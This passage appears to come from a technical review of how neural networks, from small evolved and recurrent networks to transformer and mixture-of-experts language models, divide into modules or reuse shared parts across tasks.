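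Modules can also appear under a constant goal if connections are penalized. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes an experiment by Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), who evolved networks to detect whether objects were present on both the left and right sides of an eight-pixel retina. The two sides can be judged separately and the answers then combined. Selection for performance alone produced networks without modules, which were slow to adapt to new environments. When the researchers also selected for fewer connections, modular networks evolved. A link between the two halves is penalized as much as any other but contributes little to the answer.

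The two pressures can reinforce each other. In the simulated gene networks of *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity*, modularity increased when selection favored a second target pattern of gene activity in addition to the first, especially in sparser networks. But changing goals are not always enough. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* reports that modularity did not increase at any setting in simulations with alternating targets, even when only half of the target pattern alternated.

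### One network, 20 cognitive tasks

Yang and colleagues (2019) used gradient descent to train recurrent networks of 256 units on 20 tasks, most of them common in animal experiments. The tasks included pointing towards a stimulus, pointing away from it, remembering it during a delay, and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. A separate input for each task indicated which one to perform. Saha and colleagues later used these tasks.

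To find out which units a task used, the researchers measured how much each unit's activity varied across the stimuli in that task. They compared two tasks by calculating each unit's fractional task variance:

FTV(A, B) = (Var_A − Var_B) / (Var_A + Var_B)

A unit with a variance of 0.9 on task A and 0.1 on task B scores 0.8. A score of 1 means the unit responds to the stimuli only in task A, −1 means only in task B, and 0 means equally in both. The measure misses any unit that stays at a constant level throughout a task, such as one that only signals which task is under way.

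In one network, the units fell into about 15 clusters, each active in a particular subset of the tasks. One cluster was active in tasks that require pointing away from a stimulus. Another was active in tasks that require comparing two stimuli, either immediately or across a delay. Most clusters corresponded to a step shared by several tasks rather than to a single task.

Two of the tasks show both sharing and separation. In each, the network receives stimuli in two modalities, such as motion and colour, and must report the stronger stimulus in one modality while ignoring the other. Most of the units the network used for these tasks fell into three groups.

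| Group | FTV between the two tasks | Effect of removing the group |
|---|---|---|
| First-modality units | Near 1 | The network fails the task that relies on the first modality |
| Second-modality units | Near −1 | The network fails the task that relies on the second modality |
| Common units | Near 0 | Performance falls on all five decision tasks tested |

The first two groups selected the relevant input and passed it to the common group, which made the decision. Removing either of the first two groups left performance on the other decision tasks intact.

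The network could sometimes perform a task when given a combination of the instructions for other tasks. It pointed away from a remembered stimulus when the researchers switched on the inputs for "point away" and "point after a delay" and set the input for "point immediately" to −1. Combining instructions this way failed for a family of tasks that involved matching stimuli, so the network had learned only some of the relations between tasks.

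The researchers then trained 256 networks with different settings. The activation function, such as softplus or tanh, had the largest effect on the number of clusters. More than 80% of the networks with softplus or ReLU (which replaces negative values with zero) had more than five clusters. About 80% of those with tanh or rectified tanh had two, the method's minimum. A penalty on the weights had much less effect, so clusters of units can form without an explicit penalty on connections.

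When the network instead learned tasks one after another, with a technique that protects weights important for earlier tasks, most units took part in both modality tasks and few were specific to one. Recordings from monkeys performing similar tasks looked more like this mixed pattern than like the clusters from simultaneous training.

### Dynamical motifs

A cluster shows which units several tasks use, but not what those units compute. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, addressed this by studying how the state of a recurrent network changes over time. They looked for fixed points, states the network would stay in if its input did not change. A ring of fixed points can store a direction, because the state stays wherever on the ring the stimulus put it. The researchers call a recurring arrangement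 of this kind, together with the activity around it, a dynamical motif.

To test whether two tasks used the same motif, the researchers gradually changed the instruction from one task to the other and tracked the relevant fixed point. They counted the motif as shared if the fixed point moved smoothly, and counted two separate motifs if it jumped. They note that when it jumped, a different path between the instructions might have revealed a connection.

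Networks trained on 15 tasks used the same ring for several tasks that required remembering a direction. They used the same pair of fixed points for two tasks that required remembering a category. Three tasks had a stage whose computation was unlike any other, and each seemed to have its own motif.

The researchers switched off clusters of units in one network. Removing the cluster active during delayed responses harmed only tasks with a delayed response. In those tasks, the fixed points barely changed while the stimulus was on, but during the response the ring of fixed points no longer rotated into the position that drives the output. Removing the cluster for pointing away from a stimulus had little effect on the fixed points of tasks that required pointing towards it. The boundaries between clusters depended on an arbitrary threshold, and in two of the six lesions the researchers removed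 two neighbouring clusters together.

Reuse also made new tasks easier to learn. The researchers trained networks on two tasks that together contained the motifs needed for a third, then froze everything except the input weights for the new instruction. These networks learned the third task about as well and as quickly as networks that had first trained on all 14 other tasks. Networks that had not learned the motif for pointing away learned it more slowly, and some failed.

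Networks nearly ten times as large still shared motifs, even without noise, so the sharing did not result from a shortage of units. Driscoll and colleagues suggest that networks share motifs because the tasks are combinations of a limited set of steps. Their results therefore show that gradient descent can find common steps where they exist, but do not show how many common steps a more natural collection of tasks would have.

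### Why shared pathways learn faster

Gradient descent may favour shared pathways even when separate ones would work equally well. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) studies networks whose pathways a researcher can switch on and off, and which are otherwise simple enough to analyse exactly. The network must turn inputs in any of K formats into outputs in any of K formats, which makes K² tasks, all solved by the same underlying mapping.

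The network could have a separate hidden pathway for every task, or one pathway for all of them. If P tasks use the same hidden pathway, its strength b changes at a rate proportional to

(P/K²) · a² · (s − a²bd)

where a is the strength of the input and output weights, s measures how strongly the input predicts the correct output, and d is the variance of the input. The last bracket is the error that remains. With ten formats there are 100 tasks, so P/K² is 0.01 for a pathway that serves one task and 1 for a pathway that serves all of them. From the same starting strengths, the fully shared hidden pathway learns 100 times as fast. By the time the slower pathways could contribute, it has removed most of the error, and little remains for them to learn.

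The advantage depends on how many combinations appear in training. In the simulations, sharing reliably dominated once training covered about 40% of the combinations, and the network could then handle combinations it had never trained on. The researchers found the same threshold when they rotated images of digits in 100 ways and rearranged the labels in 100 ways, making 10,000 tasks. A network can solve all these tasks with 100 input parts, 100 output parts and one common part. Going from ten input and ten output formats to 100 of each multiplies the number of tasks by 100 but the number of parts only by about ten, from 21 to 201. With this kind of diversity, M, the number of separately tuned parts, grows roughly as the square root of the number of tasks.

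This setup favours sharing because every task needs the same hidden mapping and the researchers chose which input and output pathways to switch on. The result also requires small initial weights. Networks with large initial weights still learned every training task, but they kept a separate representation for each input format and failed on new combinations. Large random weights already provide enough features to fit the tasks, so training barely changes the hidden layers.

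*Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* (Korte, Adriano and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect in networks with two built-in modules that learned one task after another. With small initial weights, these networks produced overlapping patterns of activity for similar tasks and separate patterns for dissimilar ones. With large initial weights, they behaved much like an ordinary network.

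### Reusing features and using few of them

The neural race concerns the speed of learning. Another reason for sharing is that it can require smaller weights. Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, analysed joint training on two tasks with a penalty on the squares of the weights. In a simple linear network, training then looks for the solution with the lowest value of

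2 Σ √(a² + b²)

where a and b are the strengths with which the two tasks use a feature, and the sum runs over all features. If both tasks use the same feature with a strength of 1, it costs 2√2, or about 2.83. If each uses a feature of its own, the total is 4.

If task A already uses a feature with strength a, using it for task B with strength b adds a penalty of 2(√(a² + b²) − a). If a is zero, this is 2b, and a penalty proportional to b encourages the network to rely on a few features. If a is much larger than b, the added penalty is about b²/a. Reusing features that matter to task A therefore adds little penalty, but because the penalty rises with b², it encourages the network to spread its reliance over many of them.

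Lippl and Lindsey proved that this trade-off is exact. For very small changes, the percentage change in the extra penalty per 1% rise in b and the percentage change per 1% rise in a always add up to 1. The two values are 1 and 0 for a new feature, and 2 and −1 for a feature that task A uses heavily. A stronger pull towards existing features therefore always comes with a weaker pull towards using few of them.

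Two tasks get this saving only if they need the same feature. In networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, joint training assigned separate units to features that were correlated but not identical. When the features had a cosine similarity of 0.9, joint training beat training on the main task alone only if that task had few examples. Pre-training on one task and then fine-tuning on the other worked better, because fine-tuning could rotate an existing feature slightly to suit the new task. Tasks that look closely related can therefore still end up using separate parts of the network.

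### When single units separate two quantities

Neither account explains why the choice of activation function matters so much. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) offers part of an explanation. It considers networks with nonnegative activations and an energy penalty equal to the square of each activation.

Suppose a network has to represent two uncorrelated quantities, each with a mean of zero and a range from −1 to 1. It can give each quantity its own neuron or add them in one mixed neuron. A mixed neuron needs partners so that later layers can recover both quantities, but comparing it with the two neurons that would replace it is enough to show which arrangement uses less energy. Each neuron needs a constant, called a bias, large enough to keep its activation from going below zero. Variation in the two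 quantities contributes the same energy under both arrangements, so only the squared biases differ.

Two separate neurons need a bias of 1 each, for a total penalty of 1² + 1² = 2. If both quantities can be −1 at the same time, a neuron that mixes them needs a bias of 2. Its penalty is 2² = 4, so separate neurons have the lower penalty. But if the sum of the two quantities never falls below −1.2, the mixed neuron needs a bias of only 1.2, and its penalty of 1.44 is lower than that of separate neurons.

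Whether neurons separate two quantities therefore depends on whether the quantities' extreme values occur together, not just on whether the quantities are statistically independent. In one test, removing a single data point from a corner of the range changed the best solution from separate neurons for each quantity to neurons that mixed them. The researchers also trained non-linear networks to report which region of an image contained a lit pixel and where in the region it was. Removing the corner combinations from the training data caused single neurons to mix the two quantities, but removing the combinations along the diagonal did not.

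Without the limits on activity, the networks in this test did not separate the quantities. This is consistent with the tanh networks of Yang and colleagues, which can have negative activations and formed few clusters. Driscoll and colleagues did find clusters in such networks, but along directions that combined many units, like the subspaces of Saha and colleagues. Negative activations can't be the full explanation, because rectified tanh is never negative and still produced few clusters in the 20-task experiment.

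Modules that separate quantities rather than tasks can make neurons easier to reuse across tasks. If one set of neurons represents only the region and another only the position within it, any task that needs the region can use the first set.

### A price on connections

Shi and colleagues tested the effect of a price on connections directly in October 2026, in the networks that learned five arithmetic rules. For each important weight, they calculated the share of its importance, p, that belonged to each rule, and converted the shares into a score:

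z = (Σp² − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5)

A weight's score is 1 if it matters to only one rule, 0.375 if it matters equally to two, and 0 if it matters equally to all five. A layer's modularity score is the average of its weights' scores, with more important weights counting more.

Without a penalty on the weights, no hidden layer had a median score above 0.375 at the end of training, so modules were diffuse throughout. With a fairly strong penalty on the absolute size of the weights, the deepest layer specialized gradually. Its score rose from 0.516 after 1,000 passes through the training data to 0.883 after 5,000, which is similar to the score of a single weight with about 95% of its importance on one rule. The middle layer levelled off at an intermediate score, and the first layer remained largely shared. A penalty on the squares of the weights produced less specialization in the deeper layers because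 it shrinks weights without removing them.

The researchers recombined the resulting modules without further training. They extracted the weights for addition and multiplication from one network and passed the result of the addition to the multiplication, which produced a(a + b). With the two strongest penalties, the combined modules were at least as accurate as the full network on the same rule. However, the researchers chose how to connect the modules, so the experiment does not show that the original network combined them this way.

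These results can be reconciled with Lippl and Lindsey's finding that a penalty on weights encouraged sharing, because a penalty on the absolute size of weights is also lower for one common feature than for two identical copies. It removes connections that do not improve the output enough to offset the penalty they add. Early layers can compute features that several rules need, while the layers near the output have to produce five different answers.

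Reinforcement learning can produce the same arrangement. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) trained small networks to move around a grid and penalized longer connections more heavily. Separate modules for horizontal and vertical movement appeared first in the later layers, while the first layer remained shared. In two environments, a strong penalty made the modules fully independent but moderately reduced performance. In another, where the agent had to reach the correct one of two keys, both modules continued to use the input that identified the key, however strong the penalty was.

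### Performing two tasks at once

A network may also need separate parts for different tasks so that it can perform them at the same time. *On the Impact of Representation Sharing on Parallel Processing* (Mittenbühler, Wientjes and Musslick, 2026) reviews evidence that shared representations help a network learn several tasks but limit its ability to perform them simultaneously. If subtraction and sorting use the same part to compare numbers, their comparisons interfere when both tasks use it at once. Separate comparison parts avoid this, but the network has to learn each one.

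Tasks that share neurons can interfere even if they have no steps in common. In *A theory of multi-task computation and task selection*, Marschall, Clark and Litwin-Kumar (2026) built recurrent networks by adding together the connections for many unrelated tasks. Strong activity from one task made the neurons less responsive to further input and suppressed the other tasks. With enough tasks, none could dominate and the activity fluctuated chaotically. Small adjustments to the connections could select one task and restore its normal activity, so a network can overcome this interference without using separate neurons for each task.

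Interference encourages separate parts to form during training only if the network has to do several things at once. Transformer language models are partly protected from interference because they apply the same weights at every position in a text, so one part can work on different numbers at different positions simultaneously. Two computations interfere only when they use the same part at the same position.

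### From small networks to large ones

In these experiments, tasks with a step in common tended to share the part of the network that computed it, while unrelated tasks and penalties on connections or activity encouraged the network to divide into modules. However, limited resources do not always lead to specialized modules. Caruana's network had too few hidden units to give each of its 120 tasks separate ones, and related tasks shared them. A limit on the number of units can force tasks to share, while a penalty on each connection removes links between computations that don't depend on each other.

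The argument about learned optimizers therefore depends more on the kind of task diversity than on the number of tasks. Tasks that recombine familiar steps add few parts and can strengthen the advantage of sharing, as in the neural race. Tasks with unfamiliar steps add new parts, as three of the 15 tasks did in the study by Driscoll and colleagues. Neither they nor Yang and colleagues measured how fast the number of parts grows with the number of tasks.

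The mechanisms are more likely to carry over to large models than the numbers. A shared pathway receives training signals from more examples in a network of any size, but the 40% threshold comes from tasks that all needed the same mapping. Shi and colleagues' score of 0.883 depended on a penalty that drives weights to zero, whereas language models usually train with weight decay, which shrinks weights much like a penalty on their squares. Most of the small networks also received an explicit label for the current task or had a separate output for each task, while a language model has to infer the task from text. In The Transmitter's *Neural-network analysis posits how brains build skills*, the neurobiologist Kanaka Rajan raises a similar doubt about applying the work on motifs to animals, because it is unclear what role motifs learned for specific tasks would play in a more natural setting.

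## Parts that language models reuse across tasks

In most of these small-network experiments, researchers designed the tasks, often with shared steps, but language models learn from ordinary text, where nobody planned the overlap. To find out whether a language model still reuses parts, researchers trace the circuits for several tasks and check whether the same component does the same job in each.

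### Copying a name or a colour

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, which has 345 million parameters. In one, the model reads that Matthew and Robert were at school and that Robert gave a ring to someone, and has to continue with "Matthew". In the other, it reads about a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and has to give the colour of the pencil. Both circuits work in three steps:

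1. Some attention heads detect a repeated word, "Robert" in one task and "pencil" in the other.
2. A second group of heads uses the repetition to steer the heads in the third step. In the name task, *inhibition heads* steer them away from Robert. In the colour task, different heads steer them towards the pencil.
3. *Mover heads* attend to one of the candidate words and copy it into the output.

Of the 32 attention heads that mattered most to at least one of the two tasks, 25 (78%) mattered to both. Six of the other seven were part of the second step.

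GPT-2 Medium gave the right colour only 49.6% of the time, although it always chose one of the three colours in the question. The inhibition heads were active but spread their effect over all three. The researchers forced these heads to attend to the two wrong colours, and did the same with another head that lowers the probability of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the circuit for names. The researchers needed to know the answer to do this, so the model could not have made the repair itself. But the result suggests that inhibition heads can steer mover heads the same way in both tasks.

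The researchers also traced circuits for two less similar tasks: filling in the year a war ended, given that it began in 1732, and naming a country's capital. Their lists of components show how many new heads each task adds.

| Task | Heads in its circuit | Heads not in the circuits above it |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 29 | 29 |
| Colours | 28 | 3 |
| Final year of a war | 9 | 5 |
| Capitals | 7 | 3 |

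The four circuits use 40 different heads, instead of the 73 they would need without sharing. The last two circuits also use nine MLP blocks each but share only one. Sharing is therefore concentrated in the heads that find and copy words. Four tasks are too few to estimate a rate of growth.

The overlap also shrank in larger models. In GPT-2 Large, the name and colour tasks shared five of the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the answer, but in GPT-2 XL they shared none. Yet four of the top heads for the name task in GPT-2 XL acted as mover heads in both tasks. A large network may contain several copies of a part. Tasks that use different copies would then share an algorithm, but training would have to tune each copy.

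Two tasks may also share only the way they produce an answer. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), heads selected on symbolic problems also affected answers to problems in ordinary language. Both kinds of problem required a yes-or-no answer, so the experiment could not distinguish shared reasoning from shared processing of the answer. The name and colour tasks are open to a similar objection because both end by copying a word.

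### Addition without a plus sign

Arithmetic is a useful test of reuse because the same sum can occur in very different texts. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59 along two pathways. One estimates that the answer is near 92. The other uses only the last digits. In this second pathway, a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activates features for answers ending in 5. The model combines the two results to get 95.

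The same last-digit feature is active in texts that contain no explicit addition problem. In a table of astronomical observations, each period lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and one began at minute 6, so the model predicted that it would end at minute 45. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose first volume appeared in 1960, the model had to predict the year, 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 + 9 changed the prediction to 1998, so the feature takes part in the calculation.

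Other features must first detect that the text calls for addition and supply the two numbers, and how they do this is still unclear. A new kind of text may therefore require new connections to the existing adder rather than a new one. These are a few selected examples of one feature, so they do not show how common this reuse is.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a more precisely defined reused part in Llama-3.1-8B. When asked which month is six months after August, the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. It does the same for weekdays and hours. When the researchers copied part of the model's internal state from the month question into an unrelated sum, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114.

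Addition depends largely on 28 neurons in one MLP block, about 0.2% of the block's neurons. Removing them cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the block's other neurons cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups that represent the total's remainder when divided by 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For a total of 14, the groups for 2, 5, 10 and 20 indicate remainders of 0, 4, 4 and 14. Nearly all the neurons that met the researchers' threshold for months, weekdays or hours were also among the 28 for ordinary addition.

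The researchers did not trace the separate step that converts 14 to February. That step seems to be a weak point, because the model's internal state often contained the correct total even when it gave the wrong month. In this case, the model could already add, and the new task required a way to convert words to numbers and back. The study covers one model and only questions that involve addition.

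### Heads that carry the task

If a model uses the same parts for several tasks, something has to determine which task it is performing. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) studied this in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, using 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the prompt, such as "hot → cold, tall → short", without changing the weights.

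An earlier paper, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), argued that induction heads play a major role in this ability. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. Yin and Steinhardt compared these heads with *function vector heads*, whose activations encode the task. To find function vector heads, they recorded each head's average activation on a task, shuffled the answers in the prompt's examples to obscure the task, and inserted the average activation. A head scored highly if this raised the probability of the correct answer.

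The researchers used 26 tasks to find the function vector heads and 19 others to test them. Removing these heads greatly reduced accuracy on the test tasks. In models with over a billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the top function vector heads did little more harm than removing random heads. The earlier paper had instead measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and induction heads mattered more for that in most models. Some function vector heads began as induction heads during training, but no function vector heads turned into induction heads.

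These heads are reused across tasks, since they matter to tasks that were not used to select them. But a network of task-specialized modules would also need a signal to choose the right module, so the heads do not show that the model has a general procedure.

### Combining circuits

Sharing can also be one-sided. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, trained a transformer with about 58 million parameters to perform ten operations on strings of symbols. They isolated a circuit for each operation, replaced all activations outside it with average values, and tested the circuit on the other operations.

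| Circuit | Accuracy on copying a string | Accuracy on its own operation |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | 99% | 99% |
| Repeat the string | 90% | 86% |
| Repeat the last symbol | 83% | 93% |
| Swap the first and last symbols | 65% | 94% |
| Reverse the string | 0% | 96% |

The circuit for repeating a string could also copy one, but the copying circuit never repeated a string correctly, even though repeating is copying twice. This would happen if the repeating circuit contained most of the copying machinery plus something that starts the second copy. Mondorf and colleagues also combined circuits, for example by including every component found in either of two circuits, and the combinations could account for behaviour that the original circuits could not. However, the training data consisted of these operations and their combinations, so training on it encouraged reuse more directly than training on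 ordinary text does.

### Arithmetic as a collection of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how four language models, including Llama3-8B, do arithmetic. In these models, many neurons each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers and raise the scores of the answers that fit it. The paper concluded that the models rely on these neurons, rather than following one coherent algorithm or memorizing every answer.

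One neuron in Llama3-8B is active for 226 − 68 because the answer lies between 150 and 180. Suppose three other neurons respond to the made-up patterns in the table below, and each neuron adds one point to every answer that fits its pattern.

| Pattern | 148 | 155 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The answer is between 140 and 160 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
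| The answer ends in 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The answer leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

None of these heuristics can identify the answer alone, but only 158 fits all four. It would still score highest if either range heuristic or the remainder heuristic failed. If the last-digit heuristic failed, 152, 155 and 158 would tie. Language models turn scores into probabilities exponentially, so a small difference in score can make a large difference in probability. If each matching heuristic raised a number's score by 2, 158 would be e², or about 7.4, times as likely as 155.

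In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer in the middle and later layers were enough to produce correct answers to arithmetic problems. An automatic procedure matched 91% of these neurons to a recognizable heuristic. For each of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, about 45% of the important neurons were important only for that operation, and the rest were also important for at least one of the others.

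In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three models represent numbers along a helix. They proposed that the models add by combining positions on it, much as one adds hours on a clock face. The helix also affected subtraction, multiplication and division.

The two accounts are compatible, because a collection of heuristics can be reused across tasks. One of the 28 neurons in Feucht and colleagues' study responds when an even and an odd number make an odd total, which is the kind of narrow pattern that Nikankin and colleagues describe. Yet together the 28 neurons add numbers for sums, months, weekdays and hours. Finding heuristics inside a part is evidence against a neat algorithm there, but several tasks may still use the part.

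### Skills as separate units

A broader theory, proposed by Michaud and colleagues in 2023, treats everything a model learns as a list of separate skills. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) summarizes and extends it. According to the theory, a model learns each skill fairly suddenly, starting with the skills that the data requires most often. If a few skills are common and most are rare, many sudden gains can add up to a smooth curve.

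For example, suppose the data requires the kth most common skill in proportion to 1/k², and each missing skill adds to the loss in proportion to its use. After the network has learned ten skills, the remaining loss is proportional to 1/11² + 1/12² + …, which is about 0.095. After 100 skills, the sum is about 0.010, so learning ten times as many skills cuts the remaining loss to about a tenth.

In the original model the skills are independent, so the number of parts grows as fast as the number of skills. Michaud and colleagues tested what happens when one skill builds on others. Their networks received 64 bits and four switches. Each switch selected a different group of four bits, and the network had to report whether the number of ones in the group was odd or even. With all four switches on, it had to do this for the 16 selected bits together.

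None of 40 networks trained only on the 16-bit task learned it within two billion examples. When the training data also included the four-bit tasks, 27 of 40 did. A network that can already tell whether each group is odd needs only one more step for the 16-bit task, which is to check whether an odd number of the groups are odd. Networks with a single hidden layer also benefited from the broader training, though they learned more slowly, so combining the results in a later layer doesn't fully explain the benefit. The task is contrived, and the researchers note that many real skills don't require such broad training.

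The skills were also hard to separate. The researchers trained networks on two families of these tasks, then removed as many neurons as they could without permanently losing the ability to perform one family. After brief retraining, the networks could often still partly perform the other family, though this varied between networks. In a Llama model with about a billion parameters, the researchers removed the neurons that seemed least important for predicting Python code. After some retraining, the model did no better than one that had lost random components, so they found no removable set of "non-Python" neurons. But Saha and colleagues' results show that skills spread over many neurons can still occupy separate directions, so failure to separate skills by removing neurons does not prove that they share computation.

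### Weights that serve many inputs and weights that serve few

Loss curvature can be used to look for shared computation without choosing tasks in advance. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, started from the observation that a weight direction used for many inputs affects the loss on all of them, while one used to recite a single passage affects the loss only on that passage. Suppose a shared direction has a curvature of 1 on each of 1,000 passages, and a specialized direction has a curvature of 100 on one passage and 0 on the rest. The shared direction then has the higher average curvature, at 1 compared with 0.1.

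The researchers split weight matrices into components that each respond to one pattern of incoming activations and write to one output direction. They estimated each component's average curvature as λμ, where μ measures how strongly the input pattern occurs across a large sample of text and λ measures how sensitive the loss is to the output direction. In three late layers of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, they edited two of the three weight matrices in each MLP block, keeping the high-curvature components that made up 60% of the total curvature and removing the rest.

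| Ability | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the source text provided | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original but calculated 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260. Among facts, accuracy fell most on the rare kinds. It fell by 78% for the heads of companies but barely changed for the largest cities of countries.

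The result for mathematics may be compatible with the addition neurons that served four tasks in Llama, because average curvature reflects how many passages use a component, not how many tasks do. A component that adds numbers could serve every task that involves addition and still have low average curvature if few passages require a sum. The studies also used different models and layers. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that the low-curvature components could contain precise mechanisms for calculation instead of memorized answers.

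### What a new task adds

These results suggest that a model mostly recombines old parts when a new task needs a familiar operation, such as copying a word or adding two numbers, and mostly adds new parts when the task needs new knowledge. Copying colours needed only three heads beyond those used for copying names, while naming capitals relied on MLP blocks that the two copying tasks hardly used. Even for a familiar operation, the model needs some new parts to detect when the operation applies and to convert its result.

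Growth in the number of stored facts only weakly supports the argument that task diversity favours learned optimizers, because a search inside the network cannot find out who runs a company if the name is neither stored in the network nor given in the prompt. The argument depends on how many new procedures diverse tasks require, and the evidence for reuse is strongest for procedures. But researchers often chose tasks because they expected them to share steps, which makes reuse look more frequent than it would among tasks drawn at random from a model's training data.

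## What the experts in mixture-of-experts models specialize in

Circuit tracing has to find the parts of a network after training, whereas the designers of a mixture-of-experts model divide much of the network into parts beforehand. These parts are parallel sub-networks called experts, and a component called a router sends each token to a few of them. If training on diverse text produced specialists by subject, they should be easiest to see in these models, with some experts handling mathematics and others law or biology.

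### How the router combines experts

An ordinary transformer layer has one MLP block that processes every token. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces it with many smaller MLP blocks, called experts, while all tokens still share the same attention block. The model can then have many parameters but use only some of them for each token. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) trains models with 14 billion parameters that use about 1 billion for each token.

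For a token with internal state x, the router gives each expert a score rᵢ and turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ)

It keeps the k experts with the highest probabilities, and the layer's output is

y = Σ pᵢEᵢ(x) + Σ Sⱼ(x)

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and the first sum covers only the k chosen experts. The second sum covers *shared experts*, which process every token without going through the router. Only some models include them. Suppose there are four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k is 2. The probabilities are about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, so the layer adds 0.64 times the first expert's output to 0.24 times the second's. Some models rescale the two weights to add up to 1.

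An "expert" in a mixture-of-experts model is a component of the network, and the design does not assign it a subject. What it learns to do depends on which tokens the router sends to it during training.

### What load balancing does and does not encourage

An expert that receives more tokens gets more training, which can make the router favour it further until other experts go unused. Developers usually prevent this with an extra term in the loss:

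L_balance = n Σ fᵢPᵢ

where n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens sent to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives it. Gradient descent cannot adjust fᵢ directly because it is a count, but it can lower Pᵢ, and it lowers it most for the busiest experts.

The balancing loss favors even use of the experts, regardless of which tokens each one receives. In a model with two experts and a router that picks one for each token with near certainty, sending every token to the same expert gives a loss of 2 × (1 × 1) = 2. If the text is half mathematics and half law, sending mathematics to one expert and law to the other gives 2 × (0.25 + 0.25) = 1, the minimum. Sending nouns and verbs to one expert and everything else to the other also gives 1, as long as each group makes up half of the tokens.

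Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models*, make this exact by splitting the diversity of routing into two parts:

D_total = D_between + D_within

D_between measures how far each subject's average routing differs from the overall average, and D_within measures how much routing varies among the tokens of one subject. In the example, the two add up to one bit in both even arrangements. The whole bit is D_between when the experts divide tokens by subject, and D_within when they divide them by type of word, provided both subjects use the same mix of words.

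Load balancing can work against division by subject because many training systems calculate the balancing loss over only a few documents at a time. If those documents are all about mathematics, the loss is 2 for a model with a mathematics expert and 1 for a model that divides words by type. Wang, Bhagia and Min found that balancing over a much larger set of documents removed most of this conflict.

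### From expected subjects to observed syntax

Some early multilingual models had experts that favoured particular languages, but there was less evidence of experts splitting up the subject matter in general-purpose models. Designers had often expected such a split, describing the architecture as "divide and conquer". *RouterInterp* (2026) recounts that the developers of Mixtral, a 2024 model with eight experts per layer, compared routing across the sources in the Pile, a large collection of text that includes research papers and computer code. They found little systematic difference and concluded that routing followed syntax more closely than topic.

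*RouterInterp* repeats the analysis on a newer model. It divides a source's share of an expert's tokens by that source's share of all tokens, so an expert that gets 20% of its tokens from a source making up 10% of the text scores 2. In the layer as a whole, the scores stayed close to 1. Experts could still have specialties, because an expert could handle a collection of unrelated narrow topics that is spread across the sources in roughly the same proportions as the text itself.

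### The standing committee

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, argued that a small group of experts does most of the processing whatever the subject. They studied OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which have 64 routed experts per layer, and a Qwen3 model with 128. Each model uses six or eight of these experts per token. They grouped the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test, into nine areas such as physics, humanities, and business and law. For each area, they averaged the routing probabilities over its questions and listed the six or eight highest-ranked experts.

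The lists for different areas had an average Jaccard overlap of about 0.87 in all three models. Two lists of eight that differ by one expert have an overlap of 7/9, or 0.78, so most pairs of lists were identical or nearly so. Random lists would overlap by 0.07 or less. The researchers called the experts that ranked consistently high across areas a "standing committee". In the layers they highlighted, it had two to five members and received 30% to 70% of the routing weight. DeepSeek-V2-Lite had such a committee among its routed experts even though it has two shared experts meant to handle the common work.

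Two choices in the method probably raise the overlap. The first is that the researchers read the routing only at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts usually end in the same way, for example with "Answer:", and the model must then produce a letter whatever the subject. The router may therefore be responding to the end of the question rather than its subject.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, suggest how much this could matter, though they compared neurons instead of experts. When they analyzed only the six to eleven token types that occurred in every group of texts, the overlap between subjects rose in all six models, and in OLMoE it doubled from 24% to 48%.

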